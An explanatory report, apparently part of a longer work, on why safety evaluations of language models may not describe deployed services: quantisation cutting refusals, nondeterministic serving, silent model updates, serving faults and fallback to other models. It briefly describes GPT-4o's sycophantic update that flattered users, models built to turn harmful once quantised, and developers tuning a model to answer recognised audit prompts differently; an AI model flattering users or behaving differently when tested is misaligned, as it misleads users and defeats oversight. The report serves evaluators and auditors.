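The damage varied widely by method. GGUF is a family of formats that people often use to run models on their own computers, and AWQ is another common 4-bit method. The last column shows the largest change in refusal rate, in either direction, as scored by a judge model.

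| Format | Versions tested | Quality kept, refusals down at least 10 points | Largest change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

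A label such as "4-bit" is too vague to identify what the testers examined, because one 4-bit format barely changed how often these models refused, while two others removed most refusals from some of them.

The exact sizes are uncertain, partly because Kadadekar scored refusals both by matching text patterns and with a judge model, and the two methods disagreed by 65 points for one version. When a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled a large sample, all the flagged cases remained flagged, so the main finding doesn't depend on one judge. But no humans checked the labels, and Kadadekar warns against applying the results to much larger models. A model with 1 billion parameters may have less spare capacity than a frontier model, and its refusals may be more fragile.

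Other work suggests that the problem extends beyond refusals. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that 3-bit compression made models give biased answers on 6% to 21% of previously unbiased items, and that standard quality measures didn't reveal the change. However, *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which compression sometimes strengthened refusals, and in which moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. It also cites a 2025 study of attacks on quantised models, in which 4-bit versions kept much of their quality but considerable vulnerabilities remained. An operator therefore can't predict from the number of bits alone whether a particular model will become less safe.

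A developer can also deliberately make a model that behaves acceptably at full precision but harmfully once someone quantises it.

### Noise needs more runs, and a shift needs another test

If the random errors are independent, averaging n runs shrinks them by a factor of √n. But more runs don't reduce the shift caused by quantisation or a memory limit. If the original model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the quantised version only 80%, a test of the original will overstate the refusal rate for users of the quantised version by 15 points, however small the test's margin of error.

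To handle noise, Yuan and colleagues recommend running the test several times at a temperature above zero and reporting the mean accuracy, the average answer length and error bars. On AIME'24 in BF16, increasing the runs per problem from 16 to 64 reduced the standard deviation between set-ups from 1.7 to 0.4 points for the model in the table above. They attribute most of the remaining spread to limited numerical precision, but the spread is no larger than ordinary sampling would produce, since the mean of 480 answers (16 runs of 30 problems), each as uncertain as a coin toss, has a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With enough samples, rounding seems to add little to the uncertainty that testers already have to report.

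If testers can do only one run at temperature zero, Yuan and colleagues advise using FP32, which roughly doubles memory use and running time. They also built a version that stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is nearly as repeatable.

Error bars reflect only what varied between the runs. If a laboratory repeats a test ten times at temperature zero on a private server, one request at a time, it may get ten identical results and a standard error of zero. Users on a busy shared server will still see outputs vary. The error bars can account for that variation only if the repeated runs cover the batch sizes and hardware the model will run on.

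If a shift is systematic, evaluators need to test the version that people will use. The most efficient way to compare it with the original is to give both the same prompts and count the disagreements. Suppose that out of 500 harmful requests, the original alone refuses 40 and the quantised version alone refuses 10. The refusal rate has fallen by 30 in 500, or 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Kadadekar recommends including ordinary questions to show whether the change is specific to safety. Kadadekar also advises testing quantisation before batching, because it had much larger effects on comparable systems.

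There may be easier ways to decide which versions need a full test. In Kadadekar's quantisation study, models that refused less often after compression also tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. A score based on such changes flagged all nine dangerous versions and one borderline case, and put 23 of the 45 compressed versions in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar chose the score's features and cut-offs using the same models, so the score may do worse on new ones.

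### Repeatable results can still be wrong

Batch-invariant kernels make it easier to reproduce a result and to find the cause of a difference, but they don't make the result more accurate. When a model is nearly tied between refusing and helping with a harmful request, a deterministic test produces the same outcome every time. If that outcome is a refusal and the deployed service uses standard kernels, the laboratory can keep reproducing the refusal while some users get help with the request.

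*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) makes a broader objection to testing at temperature zero. Greedy decoding produces only one answer per prompt, while most users get answers drawn at random from many possibilities. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 2% of the time at its normal temperature, a greedy test may never show it. But someone who sends the prompt 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

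The paper's conclusion that greedy tests systematically underestimate risk is right for someone who can keep trying, but not always for the average rate of harmful answers. If the greedy answer is harmful and ordinary sampling produces harmful answers only 60% of the time, the greedy test records a failure on every run and overstates the rate.

Testers can make results repeatable and still sample a realistic range of answers. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang also work at temperatures above zero if the tester fixes the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. A laboratory can draw 100 answers to each prompt with 100 different seeds and publish the seeds. Another laboratory with the same model, software and hardware can then reproduce every answer, including any harmful ones.

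## Hosted models that change behind a fixed name

Reproducing an answer exactly requires the same model, software and hardware, and a tester of a hosted model controls none of these. The tester sends a request naming a model to the provider's API (the interface through which other programs use the model) and gets text back. The provider can change the model, software or hardware without changing the name, and users may notice only because the answers are different.

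### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such change. On Thursday 24 April 2025 the company began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

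In less than a week, the name GPT-4o referred to at least three configurations: the earlier version, the updated version, and the updated version with a new system prompt. During the rollout and rollback, two people could request GPT-4o at the same moment and get different versions.

Ristea and Mavroudis overstate the effect of the update when they write that it made earlier evaluations of the model's persona and reasoning invalid. A result from the week before was still true of the version tested, and it probably described the public system again once the rollback was complete. Results from the days between the update and the rollback have a lasting problem. A researcher who measured flattery on Saturday 26 April measured a version that the public can no longer use. If another team repeated the work in May and found much less flattery, that would not be evidence against the first result.

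A study that was running when the model changed has a worse problem, because its results mix two versions. Suppose the earlier version endorsed a user's bad plan 10% of the time and the updated version 40%, and half of the study's prompts went to each. The study would report 25%, which is wrong for both. Spreading runs over several days helps average out the effects of a busy server, but on a hosted model it also makes such a mixture more likely. Researchers who used a dated version of GPT-4o through the API may have avoided the problem, since OpenAI describes the update as a change to ChatGPT. If so, their results did not describe what ChatGPT's users were getting that week.

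OpenAI knew which version it was testing, so better identification would not have prevented the release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. The company has since added evaluations that do. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, so an undated result about "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" could refer to any of several models.

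### A backend identifier with hundreds of values

Users of OpenAI's API can request a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is supposed to stay fixed. Responses from the older part of the API also include a short string, system_fingerprint, which OpenAI describes as identifying the backend configuration behind the answer. OpenAI tells developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system has changed. If the field worked as a stable reference, a tester could record its value with each result, and anyone could later check whether the same configuration was still running.

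Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 values between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent requests in groups of 100, with the temperature set to zero and the same prompt, seed, account and US-based IP address throughout, so differences in the field had to come from OpenAI's side.

| Model name requested | Share of the commonest value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|
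| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

If the values in the table have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, two responses picked at random from the two months have the same value with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, which can't exceed the largest share. For gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, that probability is at most 8.4%, so rerunning an evaluation whenever the value changed would be impractical.

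From these results Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that dated names do not lead to a consistent serving configuration. The field does vary under a dated name, but it is less certain that the models do. Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations, and OpenAI has not published what makes the field change. A new value might mean new weights or a new safety filter, but it could equally mean that the same weights ran on another group of machines. An unchanged value does not guarantee unchanged behaviour either, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the field leaves out.

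The overlaps between names suggest that much of the variation is harmless. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 values with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is 94% of the dated version's values. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which listed the undated name as pointing to that version at the time. The other two dated versions of GPT-4o shared no values with any other name. So the field seems to carry some information about the model, and one explanation is that each dated version ran unchanged on many differently labelled servers. The survey can't confirm this because it analysed only the labels, not the models' behaviour.

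To find out whether the labels matter, a tester could also record the answers and compare how much they vary between two system_fingerprint values with how much they vary within one. The variation within one value is a necessary baseline because batching alone can change an answer at temperature zero. Without this comparison, the survey shows that an outsider can't use system_fingerprint to identify a tested configuration, but it is not evidence that any particular safety result was wrong. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not include it.

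### Three faults in Anthropic's serving stack

Sometimes the provider doesn't know that its model is behaving differently. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The faults came from the serving stack, not from a decision to change a model. The stack runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

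The first fault, which began on 5 August, wrongly sent some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) of one million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so a customer's chance of being affected depended on the platform they used.

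The second fault, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers, began on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic does not say what share of requests this fault or the next one affected.

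The third fault began with the kind of rounding difference that makes identical prompts give different outputs. The model computed token probabilities in the BF16 format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, moved some steps to 32-bit precision to save time. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic had noticed this at temperature zero in December 2024 and worked around it. In late August 2025 it deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. The chips used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

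This third fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and perhaps some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. Whether it appeared depended on which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on. Averaging over more runs would not have removed the error, because losing the best token, unlike ordinary rounding noise, mostly makes answers worse.

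### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic gives several reasons why the three faults were hard to detect and diagnose. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake such as one bad token. Anthropic did not run its quality evaluations continuously on the production systems, where the routing error was. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so user complaints did not point to one cause.

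The first fault would have been hard to detect in any case while it sent only 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers. A benchmark with one request per question would have lost less than a percentage point even if every misrouted answer was wrong, and scores on coding benchmarks often vary by more than that between identical runs.

Agents send many requests per task, so the chance that a task is affected is higher than the 0.8% chance for a single request. If a task takes 50 requests and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about a third of tasks will have at least one misrouted request. The actual routing was "sticky": follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so errors affected fewer conversations but could persist throughout them. According to Anthropic, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming agent, during the period had at least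 one misrouted message.

In the opening example, testers checked a monitor with 200 planted actions. If a fault like this had affected 0.8% of the monitor's requests, there would be a 20% chance that none of the 200 reached a faulty server (0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20). The testers might then report a perfect score for a system that sends one action in 125 to a worse monitor when in use. The post-mortem covers answer quality but doesn't measure refusals, and it is unknown whether the real faults weakened any safeguard.

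Anthropic has since written evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems. It also said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

### When the model stays the same and the product changes

A second post-mortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, followed in April 2026. It attributed complaints over the previous weeks to three changes to Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so someone who tested Claude Opus 4.6 through it in March would have been testing the same model as before, while programmers who used the model in Claude Code got noticeably worse results.

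Anthropic made the first change deliberately and told users about it. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, which made answers faster and, in its own tests, slightly less intelligent. It reversed the change on 7 April. The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt to keep messages short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline, but broader evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

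The second change contained a bug that an ordinary evaluation would be unlikely to catch. If a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. A test that starts every task in a fresh session will never trigger this bug. Staff also had trouble reproducing it, partly because another change happened to suppress it in most command-line sessions. InfoQ (2026) adds that many staff were not using the public build.

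InfoQ describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had gone from researching the code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The post-mortem doesn't confirm all of her claims, but it describes similar symptoms. Logs like these can show roughly when behaviour changed, but they are weaker evidence about the cause because users also change what they ask for.

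A reported decline doesn't always come from a single hidden change. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation into complaints that its coding agent had got worse. The team found no large fault that would explain the complaints. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. A sampling bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found two extra line breaks in the text that describes the model's tools, and concluded that these made no difference. A strict comparison of configurations would still have flagged the line breaks as a change.

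Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had a fault that appeared only under heavy load. According to a secondary account, *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, users of its GLM-5 models got garbled or repetitive output that engineers could not reproduce in a standard environment. When the engineers simulated the production system and raised the load, they saw 3 to 5 anomalies in every 10,000 requests. If that account is right, tests on a lightly loaded server would have missed the fault.

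### The same open weights from different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a reference copy and compare a commercial service with it, for example to check whether the host has quantised the weights or got a setting wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for this comparison in *Model Equality Testing*.

The tester sends the same prompts to the reference copy and to the service, several times each, and compares the completions. For two completions y and y′ of the same prompt, the similarity is the number of positions at which they have the same token:

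k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

The test statistic, an estimate of a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages of this similarity over pairs of completions:

MMD = (average within the reference set) + (average within the service's set) − 2 × (average between the sets)

Suppose two completions from the reference copy agree on average at 20 of 50 positions, and so do two from the service, but a reference completion and a service completion agree on average at only 17. The statistic is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the average agreement between them would also be about 20, and the statistic would be close to zero.

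To decide whether 6 is large enough to matter, the tester can shuffle the completions between the two sets many times and recalculate the value after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value that high, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the two sources are the same.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised versions and versions with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit (FP16) weights from the full-precision original. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning used only code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

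Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (one model at one provider) in the summer of 2024, covering four Llama models from Meta and nine providers. Eleven gave different output from Meta's published weights. At a 5% significance level, chance would produce only one or two false positives among 31 endpoints that all matched the weights, so most of the differences must have been real. Some endpoints' output differed more from that of Meta's weights than a different model's output would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

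A difference in text does not imply a difference in safety. The MMD test might well flag both a 4-bit format that leaves refusals intact and one that removes most of them, so a tester would still need to run the refusal test on the endpoint. Some of the 20 endpoints that passed may also have differed, because the test misses some changes.

Later work found the test less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that when smaller models were quantised, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, that is hardly better than guessing. It also found that two instances of one model could differ quite a lot, even at a reputable provider, so a flagged difference may come from ordinary variation in serving. The two papers report conflicting results on quantisation, and the test's power probably depends on the model, the prompts and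 the compression method.

### Tool calls as a test of vendors

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open Kimi models, uses a narrower test to check tool calls on other hosts of its models. Agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests that the model writes for other software to carry out, such as a database search. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports significant differences in tool-call performance between vendors of its Kimi K2 model, and reports that these differences also affected benchmark results.

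According to the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, the verifier sends a fixed set of prompts to a vendor and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own API. It uses an F1 score to measure whether the vendor's copy calls a tool on the same prompts as the official one, and it also checks whether the calls follow the required format. If the official API calls a tool on 1,000 prompts and the vendor's copy on 900, with 810 in common, then precision is 810/900 = 90%, recall is 810/1,000 = 81%, and F1, their harmonic mean, is about 85%. Counting tool calls would not necessarily reveal such a mismatch, because a vendor could make the right number of calls on the wrong prompts.

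vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match the tool-calling results of Moonshot's own API by running a published version of Kimi K2 on vLLM. On 4,000 prompts, Moonshot's API made 1,286 tool calls, none with a format error. The engineer's first attempt did so badly that he called it "broken". He was using the official weights, so a file hash would have matched, and the problem was in the software around them. Moonshot's faster "Turbo" endpoint made 1,301 calls, also without a format error, so even two official services don't behave identically. When Moonshot AI tested vendors of the later K2 Thinking model in November 2025, it used a temperature of 1, which adds deliberate randomness. An F1 score slightly below 100% therefore doesn't prove a fault.

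Moonshot AI has since broadened the verifier beyond tool calls. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* also lists tests of image input, long mathematical answers and full programming tasks. Moonshot includes the long answers because short benchmarks can miss damage from quantisation and from bugs in the server's memory of earlier tokens. The company gives hosts early access so they can check their systems before a release, works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang on the underlying faults, and has promised a public leaderboard of vendors.

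This is an improvement on 2024, when customers had to discover such differences themselves. But those four tests measure competence, not refusals, so a host with weaker safeguards could pass them. They also treat Moonshot's own API as correct by definition. For closed models, outsiders have no weights to run as a reference. They can compare a service's current outputs with samples they collected earlier, which can reveal a change but not which version was evaluated. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) found no way for a later party to verify that the configuration behind a dated name had stayed the same. Attestation and behavioural fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers, could provide one.

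### An audit before release and a service afterwards

Outside auditors often test a model before the public can use it. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a pre-release model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the developer launches a model under the same name in April. To apply the March result to the April service, the auditor needs evidence that the two behave alike, and the shared name is weak evidence.

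Some differences between the audited model and the public service are intended, and their effects on the audit's findings vary. If the auditor measured dangerous capabilities in a version with few safeguards, and the developer then only added safeguards, the result should still be an upper limit on the public service's capabilities. That limit may not hold if the developer also trained the model further or gave it new tools. A measured refusal rate is less reliable, because changing the system prompt or filters could raise or lower it.

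The auditor can repeat part of the test after the launch. If the public service refuses 188 of 200 similar requests, or 94%, the observed fall is 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4.6 points to a rise of 2.6. The auditor can reasonably say that the refusal rate has not collapsed. The repeat gives little information about rare failures or properties that the 200 requests did not test, and it covers only the servers that answered the auditor's account that day. A developer who wanted to hide a change and could recognise the auditor's requests could also tune the new version to answer them as before.

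A monthly check would catch some changes and miss others. The GPT-4o update was in use for about five days, so a check on one random day a month would have had roughly a one-in-six chance of falling in that period. Anthropic's routing fault lasted about a month, so a monthly check would probably have coincided with it. For most of that time, though, so few requests went to the wrong servers that the check would have shown nothing unusual.

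The other option is to rely on the developer to report changes. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the EU's AI Act and similar laws treat an audit as informative until somebody declares a change. They also note that California's frontier AI law requires developers to disclose any "substantial modification". After reports in December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, regulators in several jurisdictions took action. However, it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which one xAI later deployed as a fix. A duty to disclose could help here, since the developer presumably knows which versions it deployed.

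It would help less with changes that the developer misjudges or hasn't noticed. OpenAI knew it was updating GPT-4o but thought the change too subtle to announce. Anthropic could not have announced its routing fault when the fault began on 5 August, because it did not open an investigation until late that month.

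## Claude Fable 5 and answers given by another model

A provider can also announce that a different model will answer some requests. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that could pass requests on certain topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is known as *fallback*. A tester who requested Fable 5 might therefore be scoring answers written by Opus 4.8.

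Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5. The two products share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and stop it from answering if they detect possible misuse. At launch, they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). Anthropic gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards.

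Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously, so they sometimes blocked harmless requests. It reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. But safety testers often ask about the topics the classifiers cover. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that in tests by the company Vals AI, Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

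### What a blocked request returned

Anthropic's launch announcement described fallback as automatic, which was true of its own apps but not of its API. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, switching is on by default in the apps and in Claude Code. An Opus model answers the blocked request, and the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned switching off, a block pauses the conversation.

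An evaluator who runs Claude Code from a script may never see that notice. The Batch reports that the answer itself did not mention the switch, which Claude Code logged as an event of its own, so evaluators had to search the logs to find which tasks Opus had worked on.

Through the API, a blocked request returned a refusal unless the tester had enabled fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that this refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that only checks for errors will miss it. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) adds that fallback has no account-wide setting and must be enabled on every request, including those from subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. If one subagent hits a block, only that subagent moves to Opus, so Fable 5 and Opus can work on the same task at once.

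Even with fallback on, several details affect which model writes what:

- Once a conversation has fallen back, the API sends later requests in it straight to the fallback model for about an hour. These answers contain no marker of a switch, because Fable 5 never received the request.
- If the classifiers block a streamed answer (one sent piece by piece) partway through, Opus continues from the text that Fable 5 has already written. Without streaming, Opus starts again from the beginning.
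- If Opus is overloaded, the refusal stands, so the number of refusals can depend on how busy the service is.
- The built-in fallback doesn't work for batch jobs, in which a tester submits many prompts together for later processing.

A careful tester can still find out which model produced the final answer, because the API response names it and a usage record lists every attempt. This is more informative than OpenAI's system_fingerprint, which doesn't give a model name. But the record doesn't identify the version of the classifiers that determine how many requests reach Fable 5.

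Anthropic updated the biology classifier on 6 August. Blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5, while blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Developers can also let the API choose the fallback model, but Anthropic does not publish which fallback the API chooses for each model. Anthropic has since built similar fallbacks into Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Anthropic's work on those safeguards includes considering "account trust signals". If the safeguards use those signals, two testers could send the same prompt to the same model on the same day and get answers from different models.

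### A safeguard that left no trace

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard against its use for developing frontier language models, and this one was invisible to users. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* quotes the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's tests and risks. When a classifier detected such work, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Steering vectors alter the model's internal calculations as it runs, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small addition to its weights.

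These methods change the configuration but not the model name in the response, so the usage record would not show them. Someone testing whether Fable 5 could speed up AI research might have measured a deliberately weakened version and concluded that the model was less capable than it is.

After users protested, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it. An invisible one could be narrower, which allowed the company to launch quickly with few false positives. Under the new policy, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Later testers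 could therefore see when the safeguard applied, but an outsider who tested Fable 5 on the affected kinds of work in its first days can't tell whether the safeguard changed the results.

### How evaluators scored blocked tasks

Independent evaluators had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the service a customer would get. The Batch calls these "pure" and "practical" evaluations.

Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into an Intelligence Index, included the fallback answers in Fable 5's score. Opus 4.8 answered roughly 8% of the tasks, most of them science questions. The resulting score of 64.9 put Fable 5 in first place, 3.5% above Opus 4.8. This probably understates the difference between the two models, because the tasks that fell back compared Opus 4.8 with itself.

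Vals AI published one set of scores with fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's overall score barely changed, at 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% with fallback to 55.56% without, and its rank fell from 2nd to 94th.

If both GPQA scores come from the same run, the gap of 37.62 points is the share of questions that Opus answered correctly after a block. Opus therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in a score published under Fable 5's name. The classifiers must have blocked at least 37.62% of the questions, and at most 44.44%, since Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% correctly. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions that reached it, so its low score reflects how often the classifiers blocked science questions rather than poor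 knowledge of science.

The same run can produce four different scores, depending on how the evaluator treats the blocked questions. The last two rows are calculated from Vals AI's figures.

| Blocked questions count as | Score on GPQA Diamond | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 55.56% | Fable 5 with fallback off |
| Whatever Opus 4.8 scored | 93.18% | Fable 5 with fallback on |
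| Nothing (left out) | 89% to 100% | Fable 5 on the questions it received |
| Successes | 93.18% to 100% | The most the underlying model could have scored |

The first treatment can happen by accident. *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this problem in Inspect, the institute's testing framework. By default, Inspect scores a refused task, typically as zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". A tester can set Inspect to stop with an error instead. When fallback is on, Inspect records which model served each answer and counts the fallbacks in each task, including any by a grading model.

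OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions in one biology test, which made it look less capable than related models. Counting those answers as successes risks overestimating a model's capability rather than underestimating it.

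On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, evaluators separated the tasks Fable 5 handled alone from those diverted to Opus for some or all of the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on the diverted tasks and 22.0% overall. The difference between 22.8% and 17.6% doesn't measure the effect of switching models, because the diverted tasks may have been harder.

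The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. The evaluators said that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Weighting the two pass rates by that share gives an overall rate of about 21.0%, not the reported 22.0%. A rate of 22.0% would require a refusal share of only about 15%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

The ARC Prize Foundation ran no verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic requires all users of the model to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions.

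The Batch argues that testing the model with its safeguards bypassed would not solve the problem, because the score would apply to a version the public can't use. A score with the classifiers on applies to "a moving target", because Anthropic can retune them at any time. Customers therefore have good reason to distrust both scores, but a risk assessor still needs the score with safeguards bypassed, since someone may find a way past the classifiers.

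### OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had used a similar design four months earlier for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber abilities. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

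The monitoring used a fast classifier to pick out anything related to cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model to assess how dangerous it was. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the coding model's responses that the reasoning model flagged were high-risk or harmful. The error rate on ordinary traffic was probably lower, but OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

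Many of OpenAI's early checks applied to whole accounts, so they could affect a test differently from Anthropic's checks on individual requests. If a tester ran cyber tasks in the morning and ordinary programming tasks in the afternoon, a flag raised by the cyber tasks could cause GPT-5.2 to answer the programming tasks, and the tester could not tell this from the programming prompts. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

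OpenAI began rerouting requests before all of its products could display a notice to users. Notices appeared first in an alpha version of the command-line program and were due in other versions within days. The request logs did show which model had responded. In *Ask HN* (2026), a user reports noticing on 12 February that the service was slower and felt different, then turning on logging and finding that the responses came from GPT-5.2. This is one person's report, but it matches OpenAI's description. A tester who recorded only the model selected in the menu would have attributed those answers to GPT-5.3-Codex.

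OpenAI says that, for several models, its API could also respond to flagged traffic by temporarily revoking access and returning an error. An error interrupts a test but doesn't put another model's answers into the results. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was also using checks that could delay or withhold an answer. According to OpenAI, Codex users waiting for such a check could choose to retry with a faster and possibly less capable model, so they would know that the model had changed.

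### 300 runs without a failure

An invented example shows how much a substitution can matter. A laboratory sends 300 prompts to Fable 5 with fallback on and gets no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

The laboratory then checks the usage records and finds that Opus 4.8 answered 90 of the prompts. That leaves 210 clean runs by Fable 5, and the bound becomes:

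1 − 0.05^(1/210) ≈ 1.4%

If the 90 prompts were a random selection, losing them matters little. The selection might be close to random if a mistaken flag on the account diverted them, but Anthropic's classifiers select requests by their content. If the 90 were the riskiest prompts, the 1.4% bound applies only to the milder ones, and the test does not show how Fable 5 would have answered the rest. In the worst case, it would have failed on all 90, and its failure rate over the whole set could be as high as about 31% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.014).

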